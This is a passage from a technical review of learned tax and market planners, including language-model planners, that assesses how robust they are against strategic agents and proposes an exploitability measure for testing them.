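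Zhao and colleagues then trained planners in the AI Economist's simulated economy, using workers with a risk aversion $\eta$ of 0.23. They tested the planners on workers with other values of $\eta$ and on workers that acted more randomly. The scores are equality times productivity.

| Tax policy | Familiar workers | $\eta=0.11$ | $\eta=0.19$ | $\eta=0.27$ | Noisy workers | Very noisy workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
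| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal rates | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Ordinary learned planner | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Planner trained on worst responses | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

The ordinary planner did best with workers like those it was trained on. It also coped well with less risk-averse workers, but when risk aversion ($\eta$) rose from 0.23 to 0.27, it scored 24% below an economy with no taxes and 35% below the Saez formula. Planners trained on other kinds of worker could also do badly when the workers changed. One trained at $\eta=0.11$ scored 683 with those workers, the best result for that group, but only 253 at $\eta=0.23$, 22% below an economy with no taxes.

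Worst-case training lowered the score by about 3% with familiar workers and recovered a third of the score at $\eta=0.27$, where the new planner still only matched having no taxes and trailed the Saez formula by 13%. Zhao and colleagues describe the new planner as within a standard error of the best policy for every type of worker, but their figures don't support this at $\eta=0.11$, 0.19 or 0.27. At 0.11 and 0.19, a planner trained on exactly those workers scored best.

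Their selection of runs also makes the results look better than they are. They dropped the worst six of nine evaluation runs for every method, although a planner's bad runs matter most in a test of robustness. For the worst-case method, they chose nine models from up to 15 based on scores at $\eta=0.27$, which is also one of the test conditions.

The test workers had unfamiliar preferences or acted more randomly, but nobody trained them to exploit the planner. They could move income between tax years but couldn't hide it, and they couldn't steer the planner's learning because it had finished training before the test. The hostile agents used in training did act together against the planner, because each gained when the planner lost. A greedy agent instead looks for behaviour that increases its own reward, which may not be the behaviour that harms the planner most.

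### A language model that sets taxes

Some recent planners are language models that learn from a record of earlier results in their prompt, while their weights stay fixed. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays both the tax planner and up to 100 workers. Each worker has a short biography, such as that of a teacher who favours redistribution, and a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. A worker's only economic choice is how many hours to work a week, from 0 to 100, and it earns its skill level times its hours.

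The planner sets tax rates for a year of 128 steps, sees how incomes and utilities are distributed, and may then move each rate by up to 20 percentage points. The long year matters because workers need about 120 steps to adjust. With eight-step years, the planner reached only 62% of the best welfare, compared with 90% with 128-step years.

In Karten and colleagues' detailed results, the Saez solution outperforms their planner, although their abstract says the planner improves on it. With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare 93% above its level under US federal rates, while a Saez schedule raised it 114%. The Saez schedule also did better with three brackets. The comparison favored the Saez schedule, because the researchers found it by adjusting the planner's own solution.

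Workers in this economy have few ways to game the tax. They can't hide income, because the simulator calculates it from their hours. Because they can't save and their utility in each step depends on that step's income and hours, they gain nothing by moving income between years as the AI Economist's workers did.

Workers could in principle gain by influencing next year's rates, because the planner chooses them after seeing what the workers did. The planner also weights each worker's utility by one over that worker's income, so a worker that halves its hours doubles its weight. The planner's prompt includes the best schedule so far, so workers who jointly made welfare look high in a low-tax year could bring that schedule back. Karten and colleagues nonetheless assume that a worker need only respond to the current rates, on the grounds that the economy is the same every year. Their experiment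 couldn't have shown whether patient or organised workers would steer the planner, because one worker in a hundred has little influence, the workers have no way to agree on a plan, and their prompts push them towards whatever number of hours raises their utility now.

Workers did act together in a version with elections. In an economy of three workers, two repeatedly elected each other planner and kept the third's utility about 25% below their own. They did this through the voting rule, though, rather than by exploiting how the planner learns.

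### A language model that learns in fewer steps

Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, used a language model only as the planner and trained ordinary reinforcement learners as the agents. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow only if enough other apples remain nearby, and the planner taxes picking. In Clean Up, seven agents can pick apples or clean the river that the apples depend on, and the planner sets payments for picking, cleaning and doing anything else. The third game is an Escape Room with three levers, only one of which works at a time.

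Each time the planner makes a proposal, the agents train until they have adapted to it. The researchers then measure the result and add it to the planner's prompt. The table compares GPT-4o mini with the AI Economist's training method. It counts only the steps used to measure results, not the agents' training steps.

| Game | GPT-4o mini: score | GPT-4o mini: steps | AI Economist: score | AI Economist: steps |
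|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 46.4 | 36,000 | 44.7 | 984,000 |
| Clean Up | 35.6 | 90,000 | 43.9 | 2,465,000 |
| Escape Room | 25.3 | 32 | 23.5 | 5,050 |

The language model learned far faster but ended with a clearly lower score in Clean Up, where it tended not to raise the payment for cleaning enough.

In Harvest and Clean Up, the agents share one network, and the researchers reset it to the same starting point before each proposal. In the Escape Room, the agents learn from scratch every time. The researchers chose these setups to compare planners against agents that respond rationally to the rule in force. But agents that forget everything between proposals can't accept a loss under one to get a better proposal later, alone or as a group. The test therefore rules out holding out, imitation and steering.

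It can detect gaming that benefits agents under a single proposal. In Clean Up, the planner pays for cleaning actions but its score depends on apples, so the score would fall if agents collected the payment for useless cleaning. Agents can't falsify the counts because the simulator records them.

Gasztowtt and colleagues also found that the AI Economist's planner performed just as well when they replaced everything it observes during a run with constant values. In that economy, then, the planner gained nothing by letting its rates depend on what the workers were doing, and that dependence gives workers a way to influence the rates. A planner that ignores behaviour within a run is therefore safer from gaming there and performs no worse, but it could perform worse in an economy where conditions change during a run.

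### Releasing a model to change the rules

In all these tests, the researchers fix the agents' possible actions in advance. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies what happens when one party can add new ones. Two firms, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to deal on their behalf, and a regulator chooses the rules of the market, such as whether the two sides know each other's circumstances, whether they may exchange messages and how long they have to agree.

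Shapira and colleagues took their payoffs from records of 80,100 simulated games in which 13 language models divided a sum of money, negotiated a price, or tried to persuade a buyer. For each set of available models and each set of rules, they calculated which models the firms would choose in equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by switching. The regulator then picks the rules with the fairest or most efficient expected result.

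In one bargaining example, the firms start with four models. Alice then releases a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Bob can use too.

| | Before the release | After it, same rules | After it, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's choice | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Bob's choice | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Alice's payoff | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
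| Bob's payoff | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Fairness score | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use the new model and the outcome would become less equal. The regulator prevents this by telling each firm how much the other loses by waiting. Neither firm then uses the new model, but Alice is better off than before its release because the regulator has to guard against it, and Bob is worse off.

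Leaving the rules unchanged wouldn't help Bob, who would then get only 0.40. The regulator could restore the original split by banning the new model. But when Shapira and colleagues let the regulator ban models, such episodes became more common if it could ban only a few, and rarer only if it could ban many. A regulator with more combinations to choose from can end up with very different rules before and after a release, which leaves more room for one firm to gain at the other's expense.

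They checked every way of adding one model to a smaller set, 53,079 additions for each type of game and each objective. The results are calculated from average payoffs, and no firm in the simulation planned or paid for a release. The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025. The example shows that a regulator can be vulnerable to this tactic, but not how often firms would find it worth the expense.

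### Exploitability

None of the tests of learned planners sets an agent that looks ahead against a planner that is still learning, which would be a stronger test. In such a test, the tester fixes the planner's learning rule but lets the planner keep learning. An agent plays against the planner from the planner's first update to its last, and the agent's reward is its total payoff over that period. The tester then resets the planner, improves the agent and repeats the run as many times as the budget allows.

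Call the learning rule $L$, and let $J(\pi,L)$ be the discounted payoff that an agent earns over the whole period by following strategy $\pi$. If $h$ is the honest strategy of best responding to whatever rule is in force, the planner's exploitability is

$$E(L)=\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi,L)-J(h,L).$$

In game theory, exploitability usually means how much a best-responding opponent can win against a fixed strategy. Here the opponent faces a fixed way of learning instead.

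The agent's extra payoff doesn't measure the harm from gaming, so the tester should also record the extra transfers and the loss of welfare. Hill Farm's two ways of passing for a high-cost farm show how much these measures can differ. The figures are for one year after the planner has raised its rate to €4,000 and assume each tonne is worth €2,000 to society.

| Hill Farm's behaviour | Nitrogen cut | Payment | Farm's profit | Welfare lost |
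|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, at €2,000 a tonne | 10 tonnes | €20,000 | €10,000 | – |
| Cuts like Marsh Farm all year | 10 tonnes | €40,000 | €30,000 | €0 |
| Cuts like Marsh Farm only in June | 19.2 tonnes | €76,700 | €39,200 | €9,200 |

A tester who measured only welfare would miss the year-long pretence, because it moves €20,000 from the planner to the farm without reducing total welfare. The June trick would look like a success if the tester measured only pollution, because it nearly doubles the cut, even though the extra reduction costs more than it is worth.

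Researchers already run this kind of test in small games, in experiments on opponent shaping. Lu and colleagues trained their M-FOS agent across 100 updates of another player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS earned 1.47 more per round than an ordinary learner did in its place, while the other player lost only 0.16, because M-FOS also led it to cooperate more. The 2019 auction study applied the idea to payments, using bidders that learned to exploit a seller that adapted to their bids.

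Zhao et al., Karten et al. and Gasztowtt et al. judged their planners mainly by welfare or by the planner's own reward. A full exploitability test of the AI Economist would take a great deal of computation. Its training with taxes took a billion steps, so giving an attacker a thousand practice runs would take a trillion. Language-model planners are much easier to test. In Gasztowtt et al.'s experiments, they made between 60 and 100 proposals per run, no more than the number of updates over which M-FOS learned to plan. Being easy to test also makes them easy to attack, since anyone with a copy could practise in the same way.

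### Why a failed attack proves little

If an attacker gains €5,000, the planner's exploitability is at least €5,000, but an attacker that gains nothing doesn't prove that the planner can't be exploited. The error can be large. When You and colleagues searched harder for profitable lies in the RegretFormer auction, one of the learned auctions discussed earlier, their estimate of the gain from misreporting was about seventy times the original figure.

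A search can fail to find an exploit because the attacker is weak. The adversary that Zhao and colleagues trained in the tax economy sometimes failed to converge in reasonable time, and a planner tested only against such adversaries will seem more robust than it is. A good plan may also be unprofitable for a long time. In Deng and colleagues' 1,000-round game, the agent earns nothing for 500 rounds before its plan becomes profitable, so a search that discards unprofitable plans early would never find it. Finding a nearly optimal plan is computationally hard in general, so testers can't count on more computation to show whether a planner can be exploited.

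The attacker also can't use actions that the simulator leaves out. No search will find the tactic of hiding income in a simulated economy where workers can't hide any, or of releasing a new model where the list of models is fixed. A lone attacker won't find a tactic that needs 150 drivers, so the tester has to train groups as well, and let their members communicate and pay each other.

Testers can at least check that their attacker is competent by giving it a planner with a known flaw. Hill Farm, for example, profits from a planner that resets its rate after a single reading. An attacker that fails to discover this should not be used to certify more complicated planners. Testers should also report how many runs the attacker had, how patient it was and what it could see.

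A proof, where one exists, gives an upper limit on what an attack can gain. With payoffs between 0 and 1 a round and a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds keeps the planner's exploitability by a single agent below 0.01. If the best attack found gains 0.008, further searching is hardly worthwhile. Without the delay, the same argument only limits the gain to 9, so there could still be much stronger attacks than the one found.
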